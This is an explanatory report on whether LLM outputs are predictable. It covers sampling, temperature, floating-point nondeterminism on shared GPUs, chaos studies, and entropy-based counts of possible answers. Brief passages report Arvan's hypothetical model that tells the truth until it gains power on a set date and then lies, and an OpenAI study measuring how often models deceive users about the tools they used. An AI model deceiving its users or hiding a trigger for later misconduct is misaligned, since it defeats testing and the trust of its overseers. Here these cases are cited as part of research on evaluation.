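# Whether the number of possible answers makes a large language model unpredictable

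## How a language model answers, and the argument that it cannot be predicted

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to draft letters, write software and look things up. The model makes its estimates by arithmetic, and the same calculation on the same numbers should give the same result. Yet nobody can list all the texts a model might produce or test every request it might receive. People often argue from these facts that a language model is deterministic but, in practice, unpredictable. To understand this argument, one needs to know how a model gets from a question to an answer, and what "deterministic" and "predictable" mean.

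### From text to the next token

Before any arithmetic starts, the software cuts the incoming text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens.

The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the model answers. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, has 175 billion weights. The last layer produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The result is the next-token distribution,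 which gives the probability that each token comes next.

The calculation therefore produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens rather than a single word. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) compares this to a reader who reaches the bottom of a page mid-sentence and, while fumbling with the paper, thinks of ways the sentence might continue. A separate step then picks one token from the distribution. The software adds it to the end of the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and every pick becomes part of the input to all later rounds.

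### Picking a token

Take the prompt "My favourite season is", and suppose that the model gives "spring" a probability of 0.4, "summer" 0.3, "autumn" 0.2 and "winter" 0.1. (The numbers are invented. A real model would also leave a little probability on every other token in its vocabulary.)

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it picks "spring" every time. Sampling draws the next token at random from the distribution. Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a dart thrown at a line of length one, divided among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "Spring" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.4, "summer" covers 0.4 to 0.7, and so on. If the dart lands at 0.62, the next token is "summer".

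Temperature changes the probabilities of the possible tokens before the software picks one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, while a temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, which is why greedy decoding is also called temperature zero.

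| | Temperature 0 (greedy) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| summer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| autumn | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| winter | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Picked by a dart at 0.62 | spring | summer | summer | autumn |

To choose tokens at random, computers usually use a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always yields the same series, so anyone who has the seed and the other settings can repeat a sampled answer token by token.

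Most services also remove the least likely tokens before the draw. The usual method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, often between 0.9 and 0.95. With a total of 0.9, this method removes "winter" from the example.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. It tends to produce flat text that falls into loops, so chat services sample instead. The two methods soon produce different text. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.4 at each of ten steps, a sampled answer at temperature 1 would match the greedy one about once in 9,500 tries. Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 unless a customer changes it, and that several leading models no longer allow any other setting. The companies do not disclose what they use in their own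 chat products. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, says its web service uses 0.6.

### Base models, assistants and products

A model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict text. Training adjusts the weights to give high probabilities to the tokens that came next across a huge body of writing. A high probability therefore means that a continuation is typical of such writing, not that it is true. A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

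Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for good results. A typical pair, given by Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) in *LLM Probability Concentration*, is Meta's base model Llama-2-13B and the assistant made from it, Llama-2-13B-Chat. In the common form of reward training that Aboulalaâ describes, the ideal result is to raise or lower the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends on its reward, while a penalty keeps the new distribution close to the old one. Like the base model, the assistant computes a next-token distribution, and a token is picked from it.

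Users usually interact with a product built around a model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal study of how models store their training texts, distinguishes the product from the model. The model is the weights and the probabilities they give to sequences of tokens. People can download an open-weight model such as Llama and choose their own way of picking tokens. In services such as ChatGPT and Claude, the company makes that choice, along with many others that the customer never sees.

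### Deterministic and predictable

Philosophers have had to separate these two words before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes everything that happens afterward. The idea is simpler for a program, because engineers can list everything that determines its output. A language model is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same weights, input, seed and arithmetic. Arithmetic is included because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits. The definition also covers sampled answers, since the seed fixes the random draws. A model can meet this definition and still give different answers to the same question, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes sometimes happens even at temperature zero.

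Whether a computation is deterministic doesn't depend on an observer, but whether it is predictable depends on who is trying to predict it. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the two as the same in 1820, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could work out the whole future from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the two are "simply not logically connected at all" for finite beings inside the world. A deterministic system can be impossible for anyone to compute, and a system with real chance in it can be quite predictable in some respects.

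*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) measures an AI system's unpredictability by how well a family of predictors can forecast some result, such as whether an answer will be correct. The predictors all work within the same limits on data, memory and computing time, and each forecast receives a penalty based on how far it misses. The system's unpredictability, for that family and that question, is the lowest average penalty that any of the predictors achieves.

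The same paper describes six imaginary self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a very simple formula can predict them. Predicting the failures of two others requires a formula that also includes fog. Even that formula is of little use for the last two. A passenger could not choose between the cars from their average performance alone.

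When an outcome depends on chance, even the best possible forecaster incurs some penalty on average. Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The best forecast is 0.7 every time, and its average penalty is 0.21. A deterministic system has no such minimum penalty, so its unpredictability is zero if the family includes every predictor that a computer could in principle run. According to the paper, however, finding the perfect predictor is probably intractable in practice.

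In this report, a system is predictable if a given predictor, with given information and effort, can forecast its behaviour at a stated level of detail. The level of detail matters. If someone asks a model for a joke, one could try to predict the exact text, or only which joke it will be, counting two tellings of the same joke as one answer. One could also predict a rate, such as how many of ten thousand such requests will produce something offensive.

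A forecaster who cannot predict a model's exact wording may still predict how often a given kind of answer will appear, just as an insurer can price a policy without knowing whose house will burn. The subject of a joke, for example, may be easier to predict than its wording. *Persona Generators* (2026) had models write comedy from standard prompts, and the results clustered around a few stock subjects, including skeletons and atoms. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), which is about how firms should check a model before they use it, lets the analyst estimate the probability of each response or of each group of responses with similar meanings.

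### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. With the weights, the input, the seed and the arithmetic fixed, a language model's output is fixed.
2. The possible inputs and outputs are too many for anyone to list or test.
3. Nobody can predict behaviour that nobody can list or test.

Therefore a language model is deterministic and yet, in practice, unpredictable.

The first premise follows from how the model computes. Aboulalaâ calls the network a "deterministic map" from a context to a set of scores, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also describes a trained network with fixed weights as deterministic in theory.

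The number of possible outputs would be enough to support the second point, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens. The possible inputs are no easier to list. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that real users make typing errors, write in dialect, get upset and leave things unsaid, and concludes that tests cannot practically cover everything they might send.

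The third premise takes the argument from counting answers to predicting them, and versions of it are older than ChatGPT. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argued that developers may not learn of some behaviours until a particular input brings them out. Its example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any topic, so a product made for one purpose gave access to everything GPT-3 could do. The paper added that outputs are hard to foresee even when the input is known. But it described the models as partly predictable, because a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, and developers can forecast that fall with some precision.

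Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, put the case more strongly in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American in January 2025. Arvan begins with chess, where 64 squares allow more possible moves than there are atoms in the universe, and says a language model can meet far more situations than a chess player can. Any test covers a tiny part of them. He then compares a model that has learned to tell the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power on a certain date, and to lie from then on. The two behave identically until that date, so Arvan argues that no test could tell them apart in time. This version of the argument does not depend on the first premise, since it would apply equally to a machine that rolled dice.

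The everyday form of the argument is common in discussions of chatbots. An anonymous forum commenter, writing under the heading *It is unpredictable because there are so many permutations*, describes the process as deterministic in principle but, like the weather, intractable to calculate, and too complex to test thoroughly for failures. Besides the number of permutations, the commenter argues that changing one token in the prompt can change the result disproportionately.

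### What evaluators and users need to predict

Whether a model counts as predictable depends on who is predicting and what they want to know, and evaluators and users want to know different things.

Evaluators, who test a model before and after its release, mostly need rates, and they do not need the wording of any particular answer. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the purpose of a risk evaluation is to infer how a model will behave after release, on queries that nobody has yet sent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ask how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, for instance by deceiving a user about the tools it has used, and whether it will do so more or less often than the previous model. The rates can be very small. For kinds of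 misalignment that nobody had seen before, the team set its detection threshold at about 0.003%, or three cases in 100,000. Evaluators also want warning of kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet identified, and of rare failures so severe that the rate hardly matters.

An average over everyone's conversations is of limited help to a user who has one question and will get one answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of students who use a chatbot for homework and need a sense of where it goes wrong, so that they rely on it neither too much nor too little. In another of its examples, a company that orders a marketing speech from a model hopes for something original, even surprising, but needs to know beforehand whether the speech will keep to the outline and contain nothing offensive. Exact wording matters mainly to people who pass the answer straight to other software,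 where a misplaced bracket can stop the program.

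## Whether the same input always gives the same output

The first premise of the argument is that a model gives the same output whenever the input, the seed and the arithmetic are all the same. People who ask a chatbot the same question twice usually get different answers, but this does not refute the premise. A service normally uses a new seed for each request, and the arithmetic can differ between requests even with sampling switched off.

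### One text or a distribution

A sampled model is deterministic if its random-number generator and seed count as part of it, because each input then leads to exactly one text. Otherwise, each input leads to a probability distribution over texts. Customers of a commercial service can usually observe only the distribution, and only by submitting the same input repeatedly. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore ran OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on one task, since users cannot set its temperature. The model's success rate stayed close to 96%, though the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the task's 43 software requirements.

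Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the distribution is the better description. The dispute began with the question of what a model that answered "blue" when asked for its favourite colour would have answered if the user had asked about food. Two research groups, led by Chatzi and by Ravfogel, treat the sampled model as a deterministic causal model, in which the prompt and some hidden random numbers together determine the text. They change the prompt and run the model again with the random numbers from the first run.

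Beckers objects that many deterministic models fit the same probabilities and disagree about what would have happened. Suppose that a model says yes to question A with probability 0.3 and to question B with probability 0.6, and that it has just said yes to A. Would the same random draw have produced a yes to B? Picture the draw again as a dart thrown at a line of length one. In one possible design, darts between 0 and 0.3 give a yes to both questions, and darts between 0.3 and 0.6 give a yes only to B. The answer is then certainly yes. In another design, darts between 0 and 0.3 give a yes only to A, and darts between 0.3 and 0.9 give a yes only to B, so the answer is certainly no. Both designs have the right probabilities, and nobody who sees only the model's answers could tell them apart. (The numbers are invented, but Beckers gives a general version of the example.)

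Engineers with access to the code could find out which design a service uses, but Beckers doubts that this would tell them anything they wanted to know. If a model takes its seed from the clock, what it would have said to another prompt on Tuesday may differ completely from what it would have said on Wednesday, even though the day has nothing to do with the question. Beckers therefore treats each draw as truly random, and learns what a model might have said to another prompt by running it on that prompt. Beckers accepts that the rival method is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples.

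None of this contradicts the first premise. Beckers agrees that computers are deterministic and that their "random" numbers only appear random. The disagreement is about whether to describe a model by its distribution of possible outputs or by the text it produces from one seed, and for most purposes people want the distribution. At temperature zero the two descriptions coincide because nothing is sampled, so greedy decoding is the cleaner test of the premise.

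### Greedy decoding on a shared server

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They gave each model the same eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% between its best and worst runs. GPT-4o answered 88% of a set of college mathematics questions correctly in at least one run, but only 44% correctly in all ten, and it didn't produce the same text all ten times for any question in the set. Its choice of answer was often steadier than its wording. On a set of logic puzzles, it chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but produced exactly the same text for only 36.8%.

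These models are old now, but one of the study's results suggests that the variation may come from the techniques that services use to answer faster. When the team ran the smaller Llama-3-8B on its own machines without those techniques, the variation disappeared.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers hold most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. The order of addition can therefore change the total. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model repeatedly adds up thousands of numbers at a time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company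 Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work side by side. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model computes an answer, the order in which numbers are added does not depend on which core finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had thought that the order changed between identical requests because each core added its part to a running total as soon as it finished.

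The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. A large batch gives every core whole sums to compute, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. A sum of a hundred numbers may become five sums of twenty. Other users' traffic can therefore change the order of the additions, and so the last digits of the model's scores, even when a user sends the same request.

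The server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same full set of requests gives the same outputs. A single user cannot see or control the other requests, so to that user the results vary for no apparent reason.

The last digits usually make no difference to the text, because one token is much more probable than the others, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that answered the same question on different set-ups. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, however small the difference, so the runs continued with different words. After that, the model was working from two different texts, and no mechanism makes such texts converge again.

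Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 answers went on to "Queens, New York" and 8 to "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference introduced no factual error.

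### The price of repeatable arithmetic

The company then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the GPU. The new kernels were batch-invariant, meaning they added numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests shared the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The change made the service slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Other engineers have since reduced the slowdown. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, cut the overhead to about 34%, and a project called LLM-42 reduces it further by enforcing determinism only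 for the requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) avoids much of the problem by padding the work to a fixed size, so that the fast kernels always process the same number of rows. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the smallest slowdown in *Detent*. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from switching between kernels as the batch changes. By fixing the few values that control the switch, they kept the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with between 1.67 and 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

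Besides varying the batch size, a busy server may cut a long prompt into chunks of different sizes, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program of the same kind, under all these conditions. They compared the models' scores bit by bit, which is stricter than comparing texts. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With Google's Gemma3-4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every type, and vLLM's scores matched in none of the 90 attempts where only the chunk size changed.

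Qin and colleagues also defined a deterministic service as one in which, for a fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator always receive the same tokens and the same scores, to the last bit. They built a system and used computer-checked proofs to show that it meets this definition, assuming only that a few components, such as the compiler, work correctly. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than either program in its normal mode.

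The definition is close to a precise statement of the first premise, and the proof shows that a working system can satisfy it for both sampled and greedy answers. The premise therefore holds, but the condition that the arithmetic be the same requires more than it seems to. On an ordinary service, the arithmetic depends on other users' traffic and the contents of a cache. OpenAI lets customers of its programming interface set a seed, but *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that the company promises only "mostly consistent" results.

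### Number formats

Rounding changes the text more often when the computer keeps fewer digits. Most services store numbers in 16 bits, usually in a format called BF16, which covers a wide range of sizes but keeps few digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps a few more digits, and FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more.

Yuan and colleagues compared the three formats by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging answers to over 90% of the problems in BF16 and to 2.2% in FP32. The last row of the table shows how much the same model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, varied across the set-ups.

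| | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per number | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Bits that hold the digits | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Stored value of 1.00012 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00012004 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points and the figures exaggerate the effect somewhat. On MATH500 the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point, even though nearly every text diverged. Most of the diverging answers evidently reached the same result in a different way. The two reasoning models varied more than the two ordinary assistants. They write much longer answers, which gives the text more chances to diverge, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely tokens often have almost equal probabilities.

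Running a model in 32-bit precision (FP32) roughly doubles the memory and time it needs. LayerCast is a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and the model used 34% less memory than in full FP32.

Changing the number format can change the text, even when the hardware and the batch stay the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion weights in BF16 and again in FP16. The two formats gave different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. Repeated runs within each format matched to the last bit, so each version was deterministic.

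Du and colleagues also located the points where the texts diverged. TinyLlama, the smallest model, produced different texts for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those cases, BF16 had rounded the scores of the two leading tokens to the same value. In matched cases where the texts agreed, the typical gap between the two scores was 5.9, which makes the leading token about 365 times as likely as the runner-up. The errors that built up in the model's earlier layers were about the same size in both groups. The researchers therefore tried recomputing only the final scores in FP32, and only when the top two were within 0.001 of each other, which happened at about one token in a hundred. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time, but it gave no benefit for batches of eight or more requests.

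How much the outputs differ depends on whether one compares their text or their results. On a programming test, another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the same text in both formats for only 26% of the problems, but for 98% of them the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed. On the school mathematics problems, however, switching formats turned 19% of the model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

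Rounding affects sampled answers too. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on several kinds of GPU and measured how much each token's probability changed with the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. A fixed seed makes the dart land in the same place, but the boundaries between tokens shift slightly, so the same seed can give different text if a dart lands next to a boundary. The shifts were similar in all four models, so a model should vary less if it is nearly certain of most of its tokens or gives short answers. Atil and colleagues also found that longer answers are less stable.

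### Whether language models are chaotic

A tiny rounding error that ends in a different essay sounds like chaos, the property that limits weather forecasts. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but never settles into a repeating pattern, and small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start a distance d apart, then after t steps the distance is roughly

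d × e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent is the defining mark of chaos. If λ is 0.1 per step, the distance doubles about every seven steps. Better measurement then helps very little: a forecaster who knows the starting state a thousand times more precisely can see only 69 steps further ahead.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked for this kind of growth within a single round of calculation. They very slightly changed the embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens, and measured the effect on the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the scores for the vocabulary. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two collections, one of general-knowledge questions and one of harmful requests, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on ten from each.

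The result depended on the size of the change. The smallest changes, below roughly 10^-10 in FP32, were lost in rounding and left the output unchanged, which the paper calls the constant regime. In the chaotic regime, slightly larger changes set off rounding errors that grew through the layers until they outweighed the original change. In the signal-dominated regime, changes of around 0.1 were large enough that the output reflected the input rather than the rounding errors. The same pattern appeared in BF16 and in a 64-bit format at different sizes of change, so higher precision shifts the boundaries between the regimes but does not eliminate them.

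The amplification figures in this study are often above a million, but the output itself moved by at most about 0.015, and the gap between the two leading tokens barely changed. As the change grew in minute steps, most steps had no effect and a few made the output jump, so the median effect was exactly zero. The average was huge because the researchers divided each rare jump by the tiny step that had caused it. To make tokens flip, they had to construct a near-tie. They altered the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens were almost level, then mapped which token won over a fine grid of further changes. The map looked like static, with about 800 separate patches, and the winner differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time.

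In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied whole answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They gave it prompts, added a slight random disturbance to the embeddings, and compared the hidden states of disturbed runs token by token under greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens. The distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank while the tokens matched, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent. Eventually the runs chose different tokens, and the distance jumped. Exponential curves fitted the data poorly, and the team concluded that the exponent could not be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete. They instead measured how many tokens it took for the runs to diverge.

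Jaca and colleagues still see signs of chaos. Two of the model's main components amplify small disturbances while a third restrains them, much as a chaotic system stretches and folds. The paths of the hidden states also show fractal patterns like those of known chaotic systems. They say the model operates near the edge of chaos, but note that they followed whole answers in only one model.

Long flat stretches in a system with discrete tokens do not settle whether it is chaotic in the strict sense. Computer simulations of the weather also use a limited number of digits, so a small enough difference vanishes there too, but nobody concludes from this that the weather is not chaotic.

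A more serious problem is how differences grow. Small differences build up steadily in a chaotic system, but in a language model a small difference in the scores usually doesn't change the chosen token, and only the token appears in the text. The difference can persist only in the model's stored calculations for earlier tokens, which the model uses to compute later ones through a mechanism called attention. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens. With windows of medium length, the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed. Both runs were then working from identical tokens, so they never diverged.

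The results on number formats support the same conclusion. FP32 keeps 16 more bits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If errors grew exponentially, this would only delay the split by a fixed number of tokens, and long answers should still diverge. Yuan and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and almost 98% of the problems showed no split in FP32. This result fits a simpler account, in which each near-tie is a separate risk and smaller errors reduce each risk, though the experiment was not designed to test for chaos.

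On this evidence, language models are highly sensitive to rounding errors at particular moments, but they are not chaotic in the strict sense. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can find these moments by looking for places where two tokens were almost equally likely. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how much rounding errors would make an answer vary. Rewording the question is a much larger change, and rounding errors cannot explain its effects.

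### Whether to enforce determinism

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that removing the variation would be a mistake. They claim that rounding noise and chaotic amplification make each run of a large model unrepeatable, like each moment in an organism's life, and that this may bring such systems closer to real understanding. Their account assumes that the variation comes from GPU cores finishing in a different order each time, which Thinking Machines Lab showed to be wrong for language models. They also doubt that complete determinism is practical for the largest models, but Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the system that trains its V4 model. Karelin and colleagues propose that randomness counts as constructive only if removing it would change how the system behaves. Rounding noise seems to fail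 this test, since a model with batch-invariant kernels still answers questions in the usual way.

*Stochastic CHAOS*, whose slogan is "deterministic inference kills", argues that a language model defines a distribution over answers, and that a system that always returns one answer hides the rest. It reports that models which look perfectly reliable when tested once per question often fail when testers sample repeatedly or reword the question. Dangerous answers that are rare under sampling may never appear in a test that uses greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can also reduce accuracy because it produces only one solution. On mathematics problems, models do better when they sample several solutions and take the most common result.

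These are good reasons not to judge a model by its greedy answers, but they don't justify leaving the arithmetic unrepeatable. An evaluator with a deterministic system can draw a thousand answers with different seeds, see how they vary, and still reproduce any one of them exactly. *Stochastic CHAOS* distinguishes the randomness that designers choose from the randomness that hardware and software add by accident, and most of its evidence concerns the first kind. It also grants that bit-for-bit repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, checking that an update has broken nothing, and some scientific audits. It mainly objects to making such repetition the default goal, arguing that most users would be better served by stable probabilities and meanings.

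Exact repetition is useful in auditing and training. Du and colleagues point out that an auditor checking what a model told a customer may be unable to reproduce the logged answer if the audit copy of the model uses a different number format. In reinforcement learning, one program samples answers from the model while another adjusts the weights, and small differences in their arithmetic mean that the second program learns from answers that a slightly different model produced. This can make training break down. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in this way, its rewards collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when both programs computed exactly the same probabilities, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse. Xin and colleagues likewise found that matching the two programs bit for bit kept training stable where the normal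 set-up failed.

For published test scores, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to each question and reporting the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for researchers who have enough compute for only one greedy run, because in BF16 a change of GPU can shift a score by as much as the improvement reported for a new method.

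## How many distinct answers a model can give to one question

The argument's second premise is that there are too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to list or test. This section considers only the outputs, and only for a single question. If the arithmetic is repeatable, each seed leads to one text, but sampling a model with many seeds will produce many texts, which can be counted in more than one way.

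The number of distinct answers a model can give to one question depends on how one counts them, and the counts can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. One could count every string of tokens the vocabulary allows, or only the texts the model is reasonably likely to produce. One could also group the texts that mean the same thing and count the groups, or take a sample and estimate how many answers have yet to appear.

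### Every possible string

If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^N strings of N tokens. A paragraph is about 100 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 strings of that length.

The number of possible strings depends only on the vocabulary size and the length. It is the same for "Tell me a story" as for "What is two plus two?", and it would be the same for a model with random weights. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and most cannot appear on a service that uses top-p sampling, which removes unlikely tokens. But even if only two tokens remained at each of 100 steps, there would still be about 10^30 possible texts.

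### The effective number of texts

A more useful count takes probability into account. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each outcome by the logarithm of p, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

H = −Σ p ln p

If n answers are equally likely, their entropy H is ln n, so e^H equals n. If they are not equally likely, e^H is the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy.

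In the earlier example, a model completed "My favourite season is" with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.28 and the effective number is 3.6, a little below four. If the model instead gave "spring" a probability of 0.97 and the other seasons 0.01 each, the effective number would be 1.2. Four answers are possible in both cases, but the second model nearly always says "spring". (Many researchers measure entropy in bits, using logarithms to base 2. The effective number is then 2^H, and comes out the same.)

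The formula also works for whole texts. Yang and colleagues divide the entropy of a complete answer by its length in tokens, N, and define the branching factor as

B = e^(H/N)

The possible answers form a tree in which each token is a choice of branch. The tree is irregular, with many likely branches at some points and only one at others. B is the number of branches at each step in a perfectly regular tree with the same depth, N, and total uncertainty. That regular tree has B^N endpoints, so B^N is the effective number of texts.

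Yang and colleagues measured branching factors of around 1.2 for assistants in Meta's Llama family, well below those of the base models. At 1.2, each step is about as uncertain as when "spring" has a probability of 0.97. The table shows what happens if B stays at 1.2 throughout an answer.

| Length in tokens | Possible strings | Effective number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^50 | 6 |
| 100 | 10^500 | 8 × 10^7 |
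| 1,000 | 10^5,000 | 10^79 |

At 100 tokens, the effective number of texts is about 80 million, even though the model has hardly any choice at each step. This is smaller than the number of possible strings by a factor of more than 10^490. If the 80 million texts were equally likely, a thousand samples would have less than a 1% chance of containing the same text twice.

Nobody can calculate the entropy exactly, because that would require summing over every possible text. Yang and colleagues estimate it from 50 sampled answers to each prompt. For a short answer, they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step and take the average. For a long one, they average −ln p over the tokens that the model picked, which takes less computation. They prove that the two averages converge as the text gets longer, and in their tests the error became small within about 20 tokens. They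 then average over the 50 answers and raise e to the result to get the branching factor. For a single long answer, the branching factor is one divided by the geometric mean of the picked tokens' probabilities, so a mean of 0.83 gives a branching factor of 1.2.

These figures are lower bounds. A small sample misses many rare answers, and the estimates kept rising as Yang and colleagues increased the sample from 4 to 64. They also used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which removes unlikely tokens before the count begins. Because models split text into tokens differently, they compare raw values only within a family of models.

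A small error in the branching factor B greatly changes the estimated number of effective texts when the text is long. On science questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factors of six models ranged only from 1.23 to 1.35. Over 100 tokens, 1.23 gives about a billion effective texts and 1.35 gives about ten trillion.

### How the choice narrows along an answer

The number in the last row of the table is probably too high for most answers, because the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on. Yang and colleagues measured it over every five tokens and found a fairly smooth decline on most tasks, in both base models and assistants. If it averaged 1.2 over the first 100 tokens and 1.05 over the next 900 (invented numbers), the effective number of texts would be about 10^27 rather than 10^79, which is still far too many to list.

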